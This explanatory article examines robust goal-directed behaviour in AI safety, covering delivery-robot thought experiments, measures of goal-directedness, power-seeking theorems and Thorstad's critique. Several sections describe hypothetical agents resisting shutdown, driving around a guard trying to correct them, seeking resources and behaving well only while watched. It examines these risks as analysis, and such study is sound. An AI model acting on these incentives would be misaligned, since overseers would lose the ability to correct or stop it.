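# Robust goal-directed behaviour: why it can make agents dangerous and how to define it

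## What is robust goal-directed behaviour?

Robust goal-directed behaviour is behaviour that brings about the same outcome from many starting points, in many environments and despite obstacles. A person shows it when they walk to work by another street because roadworks have closed the usual one, and a rat shows it when it finds the food in a maze from an unfamiliar entrance. Psychologists were arguing about it in the first half of the twentieth century, and engineers, philosophers and AI researchers have since tried to define it. It matters in AI safety, the study of how to prevent harm from AI systems, mainly because an agent that works around obstacles may also work around people who try to correct it.

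### Two delivery robots

Two hypothetical robots carry parcels from an office building's loading bay to the parcel point, a set of shelves on the far side of the ground floor. One robot replays a memorised list of moves: forward twenty metres, left, forward thirty metres, right, and so on. The other plans its route using a floor plan. It works out its own position, looks up the parcel point in the building's directory and computes the shortest open route. If it meets a barrier, it marks that corridor as closed and computes again. On an ordinary day both robots take the same corridors and arrive at the same time, so someone who watched only ordinary deliveries couldn't tell them apart.

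If a barrier blocks the usual route, the replaying robot stops there, while the planning robot takes another corridor. If both start from the side entrance, the replaying robot makes its usual turns and ends up in the wrong part of the building. If someone moves the parcel point to the other wing and updates the directory, the replaying robot drives to the old spot, while the planning robot finds the new one.

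In the standard vocabulary of AI researchers, each robot is an agent, a system that observes its surroundings and acts on them, and the building and its contents are the agent's environment. A policy is the rule that gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, for each situation it observes. The replaying robot's policy is very simple because it depends only on how many moves the robot has made. The target is the state of the world, or set of states, that the behaviour tends to bring about. Here, it is any state in which the parcel lies at the parcel point. The barrier, the new starting place and the relocated shelves are perturbations, meaning changes to the environment or the agent, before or during the behaviour, that could stop the agent from reaching the target.

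A utility function assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent is modelled as preferring. For the planning robot, the function might assign 1 to a delivered parcel and 0 to an undelivered one. It might also subtract a little for each minute the delivery takes. The function is part of an observer's description of the robot and need not be written anywhere in the robot itself.

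Success also means little unless it is compared with the success of some baseline behaviour, often random action. If every corridor in the building led to the parcel point, a robot that turned at random would deliver every parcel too. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) describe a mouse that shares its maze with a black hole. The mouse ends up in the hole whichever way it moves, so its behaviour doesn't show whether the hole was its goal.

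The last basic term is distribution shift, a difference between the situations in which an agent was trained or tested and those it later meets. Hornischer (2026), in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, gives the example of a medical model that is trained on patients from a few hospitals and then used at many. Another example is an image classifier that seems to recognise cows but has learned to recognise grass, so it fails on a cow standing anywhere else. The replaying robot has much the same weakness, because its list of turns leads to the parcel point only as long as nothing moves.

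### The same experiment with rats

Psychologists have run a version of this comparison on animals. *Place vs. Response Learning* (Goodman, 2021) reviews experiments with a plus-shaped maze. In one common design, a rat always starts from the north arm during training and finds food in the west arm. It can learn a response (turn right at the crossing) or a place (go to the west arm, identified by objects around the room), and both produce the same behaviour during training. The experimenter then starts the rat from the south arm. A rat that learned the response turns right and runs east, away from the food, while a rat that learned the place turns left, towards the west arm.

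Rats show both kinds of behaviour, and which is more common depends on the conditions. Most rats in this design go to the place after a little training but repeat the turn after a lot of training. Stress and a lack of visual landmarks also make the turn more likely. In water mazes the effect of training is less regular and is sometimes reversed. Edward Tolman, the American psychologist whose laboratory introduced the plus-maze tasks, distinguished broad maps, which let an animal find new routes from new starting places, from narrow "strip-maps", which serve only for the familiar path. He listed too much repetition of the original path among the causes of narrow maps. So practice can make behaviour less robust without visibly worsening performance on the practised route, which means that good performance in familiar conditions is weak evidence of robustness.

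### Robust to what?

The claim that an agent is robust is incomplete on its own. Hornischer adopts an account by the philosophers Freiesleben and Grote, who define robustness as the relative stability of one thing under specific interventions on another. For goal-directed behaviour, arrival at the target should stay stable, and the interventions are the perturbations. The claim also needs an environment class, which is the set of environments over which it is supposed to hold. A complete version of "the planning robot is robust" might be that the robot gets the parcel to the parcel point before closing time, in this building, with any two corridors closed, provided that some route stays open and the directory is correct.

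The details can reverse which robot ranks as more robust. Suppose the planning robot finds its position with a camera, while the replaying robot counts the turns of its wheels. If the lights are switched off, only the replaying robot will make its delivery.

The results of tests on AI agents, too, depend on which perturbation is chosen. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model steer through small grids towards a goal square. Rotating or mirroring the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no statistically significant difference to how closely its moves matched the best ones. But when the grid contained a key with no door to open, the agent picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves went towards the key.

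The target is often harder to specify than the perturbations. While the parcel point stays in the same place, "take the parcel to the parcel point" and "take the parcel to the north-east corner" fit the planning robot equally well. Moving the shelves separates these two descriptions but doesn't rule out others, such as "take the parcel to wherever the directory says". Rajcic and Søgaard call this the problem of granularity. A mouse that heads for the cheese may be after this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just relief from hunger, and for each test that separates two candidates one can think of a finer distinction. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because a measurement only shows how well a chosen formal model fits the system. That seems right about the unrestricted question "what is this agent's goal?" It is less convincing once someone has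 fixed a target and an environment class, because one can then count how often the agent reaches the target.

A wrong guess about the target can also make flexible behaviour look rigid. Psychologists usually call an action goal-directed if it changes when its outcome loses value, and a habit if it persists regardless. In several experiments, people learned to press keys for snacks and then ate one of the snacks until they were full. Many kept pressing the key for that snack, which some researchers took for habit. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) suspected that many of these people still wanted the snack, perhaps to eat later. They repeated the experiment on 107 students with money in place of food, so that the devalued outcome meant a loss. Habit-like pressing became much rarer, and students who had misunderstood the instructions were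 more likely to show it.

### Direction, capability and luck

Capability is what an agent can achieve when it fully uses its abilities, whether or not it does so. It is easy to confuse with goal-directedness, since success can be a sign of either. In a discussion of the blog post *Goal-directedness*, its author illustrates the difference with a zebra swimming across a river as fast as it can. Whether a crocodile catches the zebra should have no bearing on how goal-directed the swimming was. Such bad luck tends to average out over many crossings, but lack of ability does not. A weak swimmer may fail every time even if every stroke is aimed at the far bank. Arghal and colleagues therefore warn that consistent failure may reflect limited capability rather than the absence of goal-directed behaviour.

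Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, build the distinction into a measure. They define goal-directedness as the "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal", and score it as a fraction:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (best result within the agent's capabilities − random result)

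In one task, a language model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of the blocks it is given. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm high, and the model can measure each as often as it likes, but every measurement has some error. With five blocks, a tower of two picked at random averages 15 cm, and a tower of the two tallest averages 17.5 cm. Suppose a model measures well enough that it could average 17 cm, but it averages 16 cm. Its score is (16 − 15) ÷ (17 − 15), or one half. If it averaged 17 cm, it would score 1 and count as fully goal-directed, even though always choosing the two tallest blocks would average 17.5 cm.

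The best result within an agent's capabilities is difficult to measure because nobody observes it directly. Everitt and colleagues estimate it by testing the component skills separately. They ask the model only for the height of a block, record its errors, and simulate the towers that a builder with those errors would make if it always picked the two blocks it judged tallest. Most of the models they tested, in spring 2025, were reasonably good at estimating heights when that was the whole task but much worse when it was one step in a larger task, so they were not fully using an ability they had. The method assumes that the list of skills is complete. If the larger task also requires a skill that nobody tested, such as keeping track of several measurements at once, a model that lacks that skill will appear to be making too little effort.

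The measure is also undefined for an agent that cannot affect the outcome. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a stone in place of the mouse. The stone's best result equals its random result, so the fraction becomes zero divided by zero.

Robust goal-directed behaviour requires more than a high score on this scale. The agent must be directed at the target and capable enough to reach it across the environment class. A robot with a failing motor might do everything it can to deliver a parcel and never arrive. It would be fully goal-directed in the sense of Everitt and colleagues, but it would not bring about the target. A robot that could deliver the parcel but drives in circles also falls short, because its behaviour is not directed at the target.

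Robust goal-directed behaviour is also distinct from general intelligence. A thermostat keeps a room at the same temperature through a wide range of weather but can do nothing else. A program that answers difficult exam questions may pursue no target once it has answered. Robust goal-directed behaviour does not require consciousness either, because the definition is based only on actions and their results.

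Building a system for a purpose also doesn't guarantee that its behaviour is robustly goal-directed. The building's owners bought both robots to deliver parcels, but only one keeps delivering when things change. An agent may also robustly pursue a target that its developers or users did not intend, which makes it misaligned. According to the wiki page *Agents are dangerous*, how dangerous such an agent is depends on its capabilities as well as its values.

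### Looking at behaviour or looking inside

Definitions of goal-directedness are mainly either behavioural, referring only to what a system does in response to its circumstances, or mechanistic, referring to what happens inside it. *Agent*, from the same wiki as *Agents are dangerous*, gives a mechanistic definition, in which an agent has a boundary, input and output channels, a model of the world, a representation of values, and a mechanism, such as planning or search, that uses the model and the values to choose actions. The planning robot has all of these parts. The replaying robot has a boundary and wheels, but no model of the building and nothing that compares outcomes.

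Both kinds of definition give the same result for these two robots, but they give different results for a robot with an enormous table that lists the right move for every position, every set of closed corridors and every location of the parcel point in this one building. Within the building, the table robot behaves exactly like the planning robot, so a behavioural definition has to treat them alike. Its internal workings are closer to the replaying robot's, since it only looks up stored moves. If the planning robot and the table robot are moved to another building and given the new floor plan, the planning robot can still deliver parcels, but the table is useless.

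The main reason to look inside a system is to tell whether its behaviour will generalise. *Behavior versus structure*, another page of the wiki, argues that agent-like behaviour on some inputs need not carry over to others, whereas agent-like structure does imply that the behaviour generalises. The first claim is hard to dispute, but the second holds only as far as the system's model of the world is accurate. A planning robot with the wrong floor plan, for example, will plan a route to the wrong place. Arghal and colleagues add a reason specific to safety, which is that a system with misaligned internal goals could behave well under observation because good behaviour was useful to it at the time.

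Inspecting a system's internals is also difficult. An engineer can point to the planning robot's floor plan and route-finder, but a large neural network has no labelled parts. Rajcic and Søgaard describe researchers who train a classifier on the internal states of networks they already regard as more or less goal-directed, hoping it will recognise goal-directedness in other networks. The results of this method depend on the view of goals used to choose the examples. The problem of granularity also remains, since someone still has to say which goal an internal state represents.

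### Five tests for a definition

With so many proposals in circulation, it helps to have some agreed way of judging them. *Goal-directedness* takes as its starting point a literature review by Adam Shimi, Michele Campolo and Joe Collman, who went through earlier writing on goals, much of it about AI risk, and drew out five tests:

- Goals: the definition should not count every possible utility function as a goal, because for any behaviour at all one can write a function that gives 1 to exactly that behaviour and 0 to everything else.
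- Explanation: the more goal-directed a system is, the better an explanation in terms of goals should predict what it does, compared with an explanation in terms of its mechanism.
- Generalisation: the more goal-directed a system is, the better its behaviour should adapt to changes in its environment.
- Far-sightedness: the more goal-directed a system is, the longer the timescale of its goals should be.
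- Competence: the definition should require only a minimal ability to reach the goal, but efficiency in moving towards it should increase with goal-directedness.

These tests reflect what earlier writers expected of the concept, and some deserve more weight than others. Far-sightedness comes almost entirely from work on AI risk, which worries about long plans. Psychologists will call a rat's next turn goal-directed whether or not the rat is planning further ahead. The competence test fits Everitt and colleagues' concept of goal-directedness better than it fits robust goal-directedness. The robot with the failing motor could pass that test, but someone worried about what an agent will bring about has more reason to watch the robot that reaches its destination.

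## Why would it make a misaligned agent dangerous?

Suppose the owners of the office building want the planning robot to deliver every parcel except during an evacuation, but the robot's target leaves out the exception. The fire alarm sounds, and a guard steps into the corridor to stop the robot. It marks the corridor as closed, computes another route and drives through the people leaving the building. Its software doesn't distinguish a guard from a barrier, so the rerouting that makes it reliable on ordinary days also takes it around a person trying to correct it. The replaying robot has no information about evacuations either, but it stops in front of the guard.

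Many researchers worry about the same thing in agents with much greater abilities. Their argument has five steps:

1. The agent's target differs from the one its developers or users intended.
2. The agent finds actions that reach its target despite obstacles.
3. People who try to correct the agent are among the obstacles, because a correction would keep it from reaching its target.
4. Resources and continued operation help with many different targets, so the agent will probably try to secure them, whatever its target is.
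5. A small error in the target can therefore lead to a sustained conflict between the agent and people.

Step 2 states that the agent's behaviour is robustly goal-directed. Robustness also supports the claim in step 5 that the conflict is sustained, since a conflict lasts only if the agent keeps going after the first attempt to stop it. Robustness supports step 3 only if the environment class includes attempts to correct the agent. For example, the planning robot is robust to a guard who stands in a corridor, but not to one who picks it up.

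The rest of the argument needs other premises. Whether agents end up with unintended targets depends on how people specify and train them. Instrumental convergence, the claim that resources and continued operation are useful, is a separate premise. How much damage a conflict does depends on the agent's abilities and on how much of the world its target concerns. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) outlines the usual argument for existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster), starting with the premise that superhuman AI systems are likely to be goal-directed. *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of arguments for catastrophic risk by Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, also presents dangerous power-seeking as likely only under certain assumptions.

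### The misspecified goal argument

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah summarises the argument in the 2018 blog post *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* that very intelligent AI systems will make long-term plans to achieve their goals, and that if those goals are "even slightly misspecified", the systems will work against people. The best plan for a slightly wrong goal can be terrible by the standard of the right one. For example, the computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a superintelligent system whose goal is to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It gives every living person tumours, because that is the fastest way to run its trials.

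Shah thinks people call an agent goal-directed mainly to predict what it will do in new circumstances. Shah's example is a pair of noughts-and-crosses programs, one that searches for its moves, like the planning robot, and one that looks them up, like the table robot. If someone changes the rules so that three in a row loses, the search program still plays well, while the table program loses to almost anyone. A person reaching for the off switch is also a new circumstance, and people who predict that an agent will resist are assuming it will again do whatever best achieves its goal.

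The assumption that intelligence brings goals with it may be wrong. Shah points out that people tend to see a goal behind any impressive result they can't explain, and stop seeing it once they understand the mechanism. If "it is pursuing a goal" is only a default description of a poorly understood system, there is little reason to expect the description to hold in extreme situations. Shah nevertheless accepts the misspecified goal argument for AI systems that do have goals. A commenter on the post offers a version that doesn't need the assumption. The commenter argues that some people will want agents that are better than humans at achieving goals, that others will build their own to compete, and that by then people may still not know how to specify the goals correctly.

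Testing an agent in many environments partly answers Shah's doubt, because a record of success is better evidence than an impression. But the argument is most worrying when applied to situations in which an agent could permanently escape human control, and these are the hardest to include in a test.

### When instrumental goals become dangerous

An instrumental goal is one that an agent pursues because it helps achieve another goal. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard statement of instrumental convergence, the idea that some instrumental goals would make an agent more likely to achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Bostrom's candidates include surviving, keeping one's goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources.

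The AI researcher Richard Ngo argues that these goals are dangerous only in some agents. The agent's final goals must be large enough in scale to benefit from them, and the agent must pursue them even when they lead to extreme outcomes. Ngo breaks this kind of goal-directed agency down into six components:

- Self-awareness: the agent understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour has effects there.
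- Planning: it considers many possible sequences of actions, including long ones.
- Consequentialism: it judges plans by the value of their outcomes.
- Scale: effects that are far away or far in the future influence its choices.
- Coherence: the whole system works towards the plan it judges best, without internal conflict.
- Flexibility: it adapts its plans when circumstances change.

Each component comes in degrees, and Ngo doesn't regard the list as complete. Flexibility is the component closest to robust goal-directed behaviour, and a system can be fairly flexible while having little of the rest. A satnav, for example, changes its route when traffic builds up but plans nothing beyond the journey. An agent with all six components still wouldn't necessarily be dangerous, because the content of its goal matters too. If its goal were to remain subordinate to people, it might never seek influence.

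Ngo argues that agents could acquire large-scale goals, even though scale seems the easiest component to withhold. Developers train agents on tasks much smaller than running a company or a country, but goals learned on a small scale can grow. Humans evolved in small groups, yet some now try to affect the whole world for centuries to come. People may also give agents large-scale goals directly. Alexander Turner, an AI researcher who rejects several common arguments for catastrophe in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, still worries about people turning AI models into agents and instructing them to complete large-scale projects.

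### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Turner is also the lead author of *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith et al., 2019), the best-known attempt to prove a form of instrumental convergence. Turner and colleagues study agents in Markov decision processes, which are simplified environments with a finite number of states, where the agent's current state and action determine the probability of each next state. A reward function gives every state a number, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible over time. Turner and colleagues ask which actions are optimal for most reward functions.

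A small decision tree shows the idea. A technician is about to switch the delivery robot off for good. The robot can allow this or drive away, and if it drives away it can settle in either the east wing or the west wing. There are thus three possible final states, and the robot collects the reward of whichever one it ends up in. Three different rewards, say 1, 2 and 3, can go to the three states in six ways:

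| Reward for being off | Reward for east wing | Reward for west wing | Optimal first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | allow shutdown |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | allow shutdown |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | drive away |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | drive away |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | drive away |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | drive away |

Driving away is optimal in four of the six cases because it leaves the robot two outcomes that could have the highest reward, while shutdown leaves only one. The set-up doesn't give the robot any dislike of being off. If the building had nine places to settle, driving away would be optimal in nine cases out of ten.

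Turner and colleagues prove a general version. Suppose the options after one action include a copy of the options after a second action, once the states are relabelled. Then, under some technical conditions, the first action is optimal for at least as many rearrangements of any reward function's rewards among the states as the second. They define a state's power as, roughly, the best reward the agent can obtain from there on, averaged over reward functions. If each reward is a random number between 0 and 1, being off has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw, and the position after driving away has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws.

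Turner and colleagues show that the same tendency holds for agents that maximise their long-run average reward in many environments with a shutdown state that the agent can't leave. One example is Pac-Man with its usual rules but arbitrary rewards. For most rewards, such an agent avoids immediate death, because "game over" is a single final state and staying alive leaves thousands of alternatives available.

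The theorems have several limits, most of which Turner and colleagues state. In the theorems, "most reward functions" means most rearrangements of a reward function's values, but developers don't choose reward functions by shuffling numbers. The proofs cover optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can fully observe, whereas policies learned in complex environments are rarely optimal. Actions that lead to more power aren't always optimal. In one example, such an action is a detour and is optimal with a probability of only one third. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents, but they don't prove it.

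Ngo's more fundamental objection was that the optimal policy for anything like the real world would be impossibly complex, so results about optimal policies may mislead people about real agents. Turner later agreed that thinking about optimal policies had been misguided, but maintained that the theorems are informative about agents that plan with an internal utility function.

### Thorstad's criticism

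In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that neither the informal arguments nor the theorems support the form of instrumental convergence that the case for catastrophe needs. He separates three increasingly strong claims that other writers often treat as one: that power would help with many goals, that many agents would pursue it, and that many agents would pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. The case for catastrophe needs the third. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but it doesn't follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

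Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, similarly objects in a January 2026 essay that the usual argument assumes a model with one narrow goal and nothing else to restrain it. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, recommends the essay more for its remedies than its warnings.

Thorstad accepts that AI systems will be misaligned to some degree, but thinks the degree matters a lot. A system that slightly overvalues people drinking green tea is misaligned but no threat. Researchers have documented agents that learned the wrong goal, such as one trained to open chests with keys that instead collected keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad replies that many of these examples involve very simple systems, and that none is nearly as misaligned as a catastrophe would require. He also put Russell's cancer case to GPT-4o, an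 older OpenAI model, asking whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

This is good evidence that language models can recognise the flaw in a crude goal. It is much weaker evidence about what an agent would do in the middle of a long task with real obstacles. Only tests and incidents involving agents can provide stronger evidence. In an earlier version of the argument, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), Thorstad distinguishes moral understanding from moral motivation and says that one can't simply assume superintelligent agents will lack the motivation. Assuming that they will have it would also need justification.

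Thorstad objects that the theorems Turner and colleagues prove are about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, not about disempowering humanity. An agent whose goal is to save the whales also has a reason to stay switched on, but it might use its power only to save them.

He then challenges the counting argument by replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can enter but never leave, in which it does things like counting sheep. With ten such states and two wings of the building in the robot's decision tree, entering Dreamland would be optimal for ten of every twelve arrangements. If such counts predict behaviour, developers have an easy way to make agents retire. But if a sophisticated agent would treat all the sheep-counting states as much the same as being off, the number of states is not a good guide to its behaviour.

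Thorstad's last objection is that an agent acts on the values it has rather than on rearrangements of them. Someone who would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her would become a robber if the values placed on those two acts were swapped, but that doesn't make the person's honesty a matter of luck. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of things the person could do increases the number of arrangements that favour crime, but hardly makes the person more likely to commit one. Similarly, we can't infer much about an agent from a count of possible values without knowing how training shapes the values it has.

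### The best reply

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, answers the 2024 version of Thorstad's argument with a more modest theorem. Tarsney models an agent's situation as a decision tree of choices and chance events, and assumes the agent maximises expected utility. In this model, an agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes. Tarsney treats the agent's utility function as random and assumes little about it: no outcome is favoured in advance, no pattern of preferences is ruled out, and the agent isn't indifferent between all the outcomes.

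Such an agent is more likely to take one branch of the tree than another if it offers everything the other does and more. If the branch extends the agent's range of outcomes in every direction, the agent will almost certainly take it, and will even accept some risk to reach it. Survival is a natural example, because a destroyed agent can no longer influence anything, whereas a surviving agent can usually produce the result its destruction would have led to by doing nothing.

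This deals with Dreamland fairly well. Suppose the delivery robot can still switch itself off after driving away. Driving away then keeps all three final states reachable, and allowing shutdown at once is never better unless the robot loses something by waiting. Splitting "off" into ten sheep-counting states doesn't change this, provided the robot can still enter them later, because the comparison no longer depends on how many states each option leads to.

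Tarsney acknowledges that most real choices open some options and close others, and that in such cases no general ranking by power can predict what an agent with unknown goals will do. An agent that finds nearly every outcome acceptable mainly wants to avoid the few bad ones, while an agent that likes only one outcome wants to make that one more probable. The result is most informative about agents with a good chance of nearly absolute power, which almost any of them would find attractive. It may predict little in a world with many powerful actors, where seeking power is risky and requires sacrifices. Tarsney doesn't argue that real agents' goals resemble random ones, or that aligning these agents will be difficult.

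The argument in Clark's *The Veto Variable* (2026) does not rely on random goals. Suppose the robot would deliver 100 parcels if left alone, but there is a 10% chance that people will switch it off before it starts, so it can expect to deliver 90. It would give up as many as ten deliveries to eliminate the risk of shutdown, and a similar calculation works for almost any target that takes time to reach. Clark assumes that the agent treats its target as settled and does not treat being overruled as useful information. He concedes that the calculation gives the direction of the incentive but not its size. The easiest way to avoid being overruled may be to do what people want.

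Neither Tarsney nor Clark shows that most capable agents would go as far as disempowering humanity, so Thorstad's main point stands. They do show that an agent with a fixed target has some reason to avoid correction, whether or not that target is malicious. Step 4 is therefore sound as a claim about incentives but unproven as a prediction about behaviour. Step 5 doesn't always require an agent to seek power over humanity, because one that resists correction for a week inside a hospital's computer system could do serious harm.

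### What has to be added to robustness

Robustness alone doesn't make an agent dangerous. A thermostat keeps a room warm through frost and storms, and even if someone opens a window to cool the room, it counteracts this by switching the heating on. But it can only switch the heating on and off, so it can't stop someone from unplugging it.

A chess program is a harder case, because its whole task is to win against an opponent who is trying to stop it. It anticipates its opponent's replies and can beat the strongest human players from a huge variety of positions. Yet anyone can close the program mid-game. It can't prevent this because its only actions are legal moves and its target is a position on the board, and no board position represents the computer being unplugged.

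But in 2008 the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro warned, in a passage that Clark quotes, that a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off and try to copy itself onto other machines unless it was designed very carefully. Omohundro's robot differs from an ordinary chess program in several ways unrelated to how well it plays.

How dangerous a misaligned agent is depends partly on the range of actions it can take. A delivery robot that can only drive has few ways to avoid correction. If its owners also let it open doors, send emails and run programs on other computers, it has many more, even if its planning ability stays the same.

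The time horizon of an agent's goal matters too. If a robot's goal is to deliver one parcel by six o'clock, switching it off at seven doesn't interfere with that goal. But if its goal is to keep parcels moving for ten years, a shutdown tonight would prevent almost all of that work.

How much an agent benefits from additional resources depends on the scope of its target. It needs a battery and a clear corridor to deliver a single parcel, but could use any number of robots and buildings to deliver as many parcels as possible. Even with the narrower target, an agent that maximises the probability of delivery can always gain a little from another precaution, so it still has some incentive to acquire resources. But the gain soon becomes tiny, and even a small penalty for causing trouble would outweigh it.

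Finally, the agent needs a model of people as obstacles to its target. The delivery robot got past the guard without one, so some harm is possible without such a model. But the robot couldn't foresee that the guard would try to stop it, so it couldn't prepare. With such a model, it could choose a corridor that the guard wasn't watching, or behave perfectly until the guard went home. However, an agent with the same model has a reason to obey if it is unsure of its target and treats an order to stop as evidence about what people want.

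## Do difficult tasks require it?

If robust goal-directed behaviour makes misaligned agents more dangerous, developers might try to build very capable systems that lack it. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks this won't work for long and difficult tasks. In 2023 language models didn't seem to want anything, and some people took this as evidence against the older worries about agents. Soares replied in the blog post *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* that the same models were bad at long tasks, such as large engineering projects, and that their lack of wants and their weakness at long tasks were "more-or-less the same fact". AI systems have since become much better at long tasks, so it matters more whether Soares was right.

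### What long tasks demand

To finish a long task, a system has to bring about one of a few outcomes in a large world that it can't fully observe, and things will go wrong along the way. If it started pursuing something else after every surprise, it would rarely finish. To finish reliably, it has to notice what went wrong, find a way around it and keep pursuing the same outcome.

Soares says that an AI "wants" an outcome "in the behaviorist sense" if it causes that outcome from many starting set-ups and despite many kinds of obstacle. This is nearly the definition of robust goal-directed behaviour, and it doesn't depend on whether the AI has feelings or how it works inside. Soares borrows an example from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky: nobody would say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but people might start talking about a blender's goals if it spat out its oranges, crawled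 to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in. Robust goal-directed behaviour comes in degrees. A chess program that wins however its opponent moves has some of it, but only on the board.

Soares also claims, with less argument, that an AI may want a different outcome from the one its developers trained it to produce. Humans evolved to want good meals and admiring friends, and pursuing these once led them to leave many descendants. Their invention of birth control showed that they had never been aiming at descendants as such.

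Soares calls the link between long tasks and wanting almost a tautology. Part of it is a tautology, since a system that reliably completes a task involving obstacles reaches a target despite those obstacles. But this establishes robustness only over the task's environment class. If a system gets bridges built despite late deliveries and bad soil, we still don't know what it would do if its owners cancelled a bridge. Predicting that requires a claim about how the system deals with obstacles.

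### Why a system can't prepare every response

Jeremy Gillen and Peter Barnett make such a claim in *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes* (2024). They consider AI systems that could do science on the scale of the Manhattan Project, which took three years to produce an atomic bomb, or of a cure for cancer. Nobody can list the steps to a cure for cancer the way a recipe lists the steps for a cake, so people can specify such a task only by its outcome. They might describe success as a treatment that removes every cancer cell and leaves the patient otherwise unharmed.

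The obstacles in these tasks are also new and varied. Someone designing a rocket may have to renegotiate with the steel supplier, or find another, because the steel fails its tests. A programmer may have to invent a new way of storing data. Successful responses to these problems have little in common except that they lead to the outcome.

The robot with the enormous table of moves shows why a system can't prepare all its responses in advance. Suppose the building has 20 corridors, each open or closed, 100 positions for the robot and 50 possible places for the parcel point. The table then needs 2²⁰ × 100 × 50 entries, or about five billion. Ten more corridors would raise the number to more than five trillion. The planning robot only has to compute routes around the barriers it meets.

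Gillen and Barnett make this point about computation and add another about generalisation. Whoever fills in the table can include only obstacles they have thought of, so it has no entry for a flooded floor. A system that stores the outcome can at least try to work out a response. Gillen and Barnett conclude that a system capable of such tasks must work out strategies as obstacles appear and have some way of recognising which actions lead to success. Whether this requires a model of the world is a separate question.

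Gillen and Barnett then argue by induction that a system that has overcome a hundred obstacles on the way to an outcome will probably overcome another of roughly the same kind, including some that its developers didn't want it to overcome. This depends on which obstacles count as the same kind. Bad steel and a cancelled budget would both stop the rocket, but an honest engineer who looks for another supplier when the steel is bad doesn't forge a signature when the budget is cancelled. The argument makes robustness to technical obstacles very likely in a system that can do these tasks, and robustness to human correction plausible but much less certain.

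### Outcomes and constraints

Gillen and Barnett call a goal consequentialist if its success depends only on what the world is like later, whatever path led there. They express this with mutual information (MI), a measure of how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

MI(a ; g | s) ≤ ε

Here *a* stands for the agent's early actions, *g* for the goal, *s* for a short sequence of later states and ε for a small number. An observer who knows the later states learns almost nothing more from the early actions about whether the agent achieved the goal. For example, if the goal is to have the parcel at the parcel point at six o'clock, someone who knows where the parcel is at six learns nothing more about success from knowing the route.

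Gillen and Barnett describe *g* as the agent's internal representation of its goal, but explain the formula in terms of whether the goal was achieved. The second reading works better. If a robot's motor fails halfway through moving a parcel, its moves up to that point reveal more about its goal than the parcel's final position does.

A constraint such as "stay out of the canteen" depends instead on the robot's moves and positions along the way. Anyone who knows these can tell whether the robot obeyed without knowing where the parcel ends up. Many tasks combine constraints with a desired outcome, as chess does with its rules for legal moves and the aim of checkmate.

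The distinction depends on how much the later state includes. If it included a record of every move, even "stayed out of the canteen" would count as an outcome, because it could be checked against the record. Gillen and Barnett suggest counting only the facts about the future that matter to the goal. This is partly circular, since one has to know the goal to know which facts matter.

They expect powerful systems to have both kinds of goal, and to do most of their problem-solving in pursuit of outcomes. Simple constraints leave loopholes. For example, a system that is forbidden to say anything false can still mislead people by choosing which truths to tell.

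Gillen and Barnett concede that a system can be more or less consequentialist. A walking robot may recover from a gentle poke but not from a fall. Another system may overcome many obstacles but handle probabilities badly, taking a series of bets that is certain to lose money. People often give up before they succeed, yet they have been consequentialist enough to reshape the world. So Gillen and Barnett don't claim that a capable system must maximise a utility function or pursue its outcome by any means necessary. In a later review of the report, Gillen preferred to say that difficult tasks require beliefs that match reality, because readers too easily infer more than is meant from talk of goals.

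### Systems that only give advice

Some of Soares's critics deny that the system doing the difficult thinking needs to want anything. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano imagines a model that is good at identifying which action would produce the most of some quantity X. To test whether the model wants X, Christiano would ask it which action would produce the most Y. If it switches to Y without trouble, it may just be good at predicting consequences.

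Soares had already argued that such advice can't come all at once. A complete plan for a programme of biology experiments would need a branch for every possible result, and some branches would have to contain theories that nobody has thought of yet. But people can ask the adviser again after each surprise. One commenter imagines a six-month project in which people rate each hour of an AI's work by how useful it seems for the whole project. Training on those ratings seems more likely to produce an AI that aims to please the raters than one that aims at the result six months away. The commenter leaves open how much this training would reduce performance.

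This reply works for the adviser but not for the larger system that includes it. Suppose the planning robot has no motor and only advises, displaying a direction at each junction while a porter pushes the trolley. The robot delivers nothing by itself, but together the robot and the porter get parcels through despite closed corridors. The porter can also refuse a bad instruction. But a porter is slow, so the owners have a reason to replace him with a motor that obeys every instruction, which would remove that safeguard without changing the adviser.

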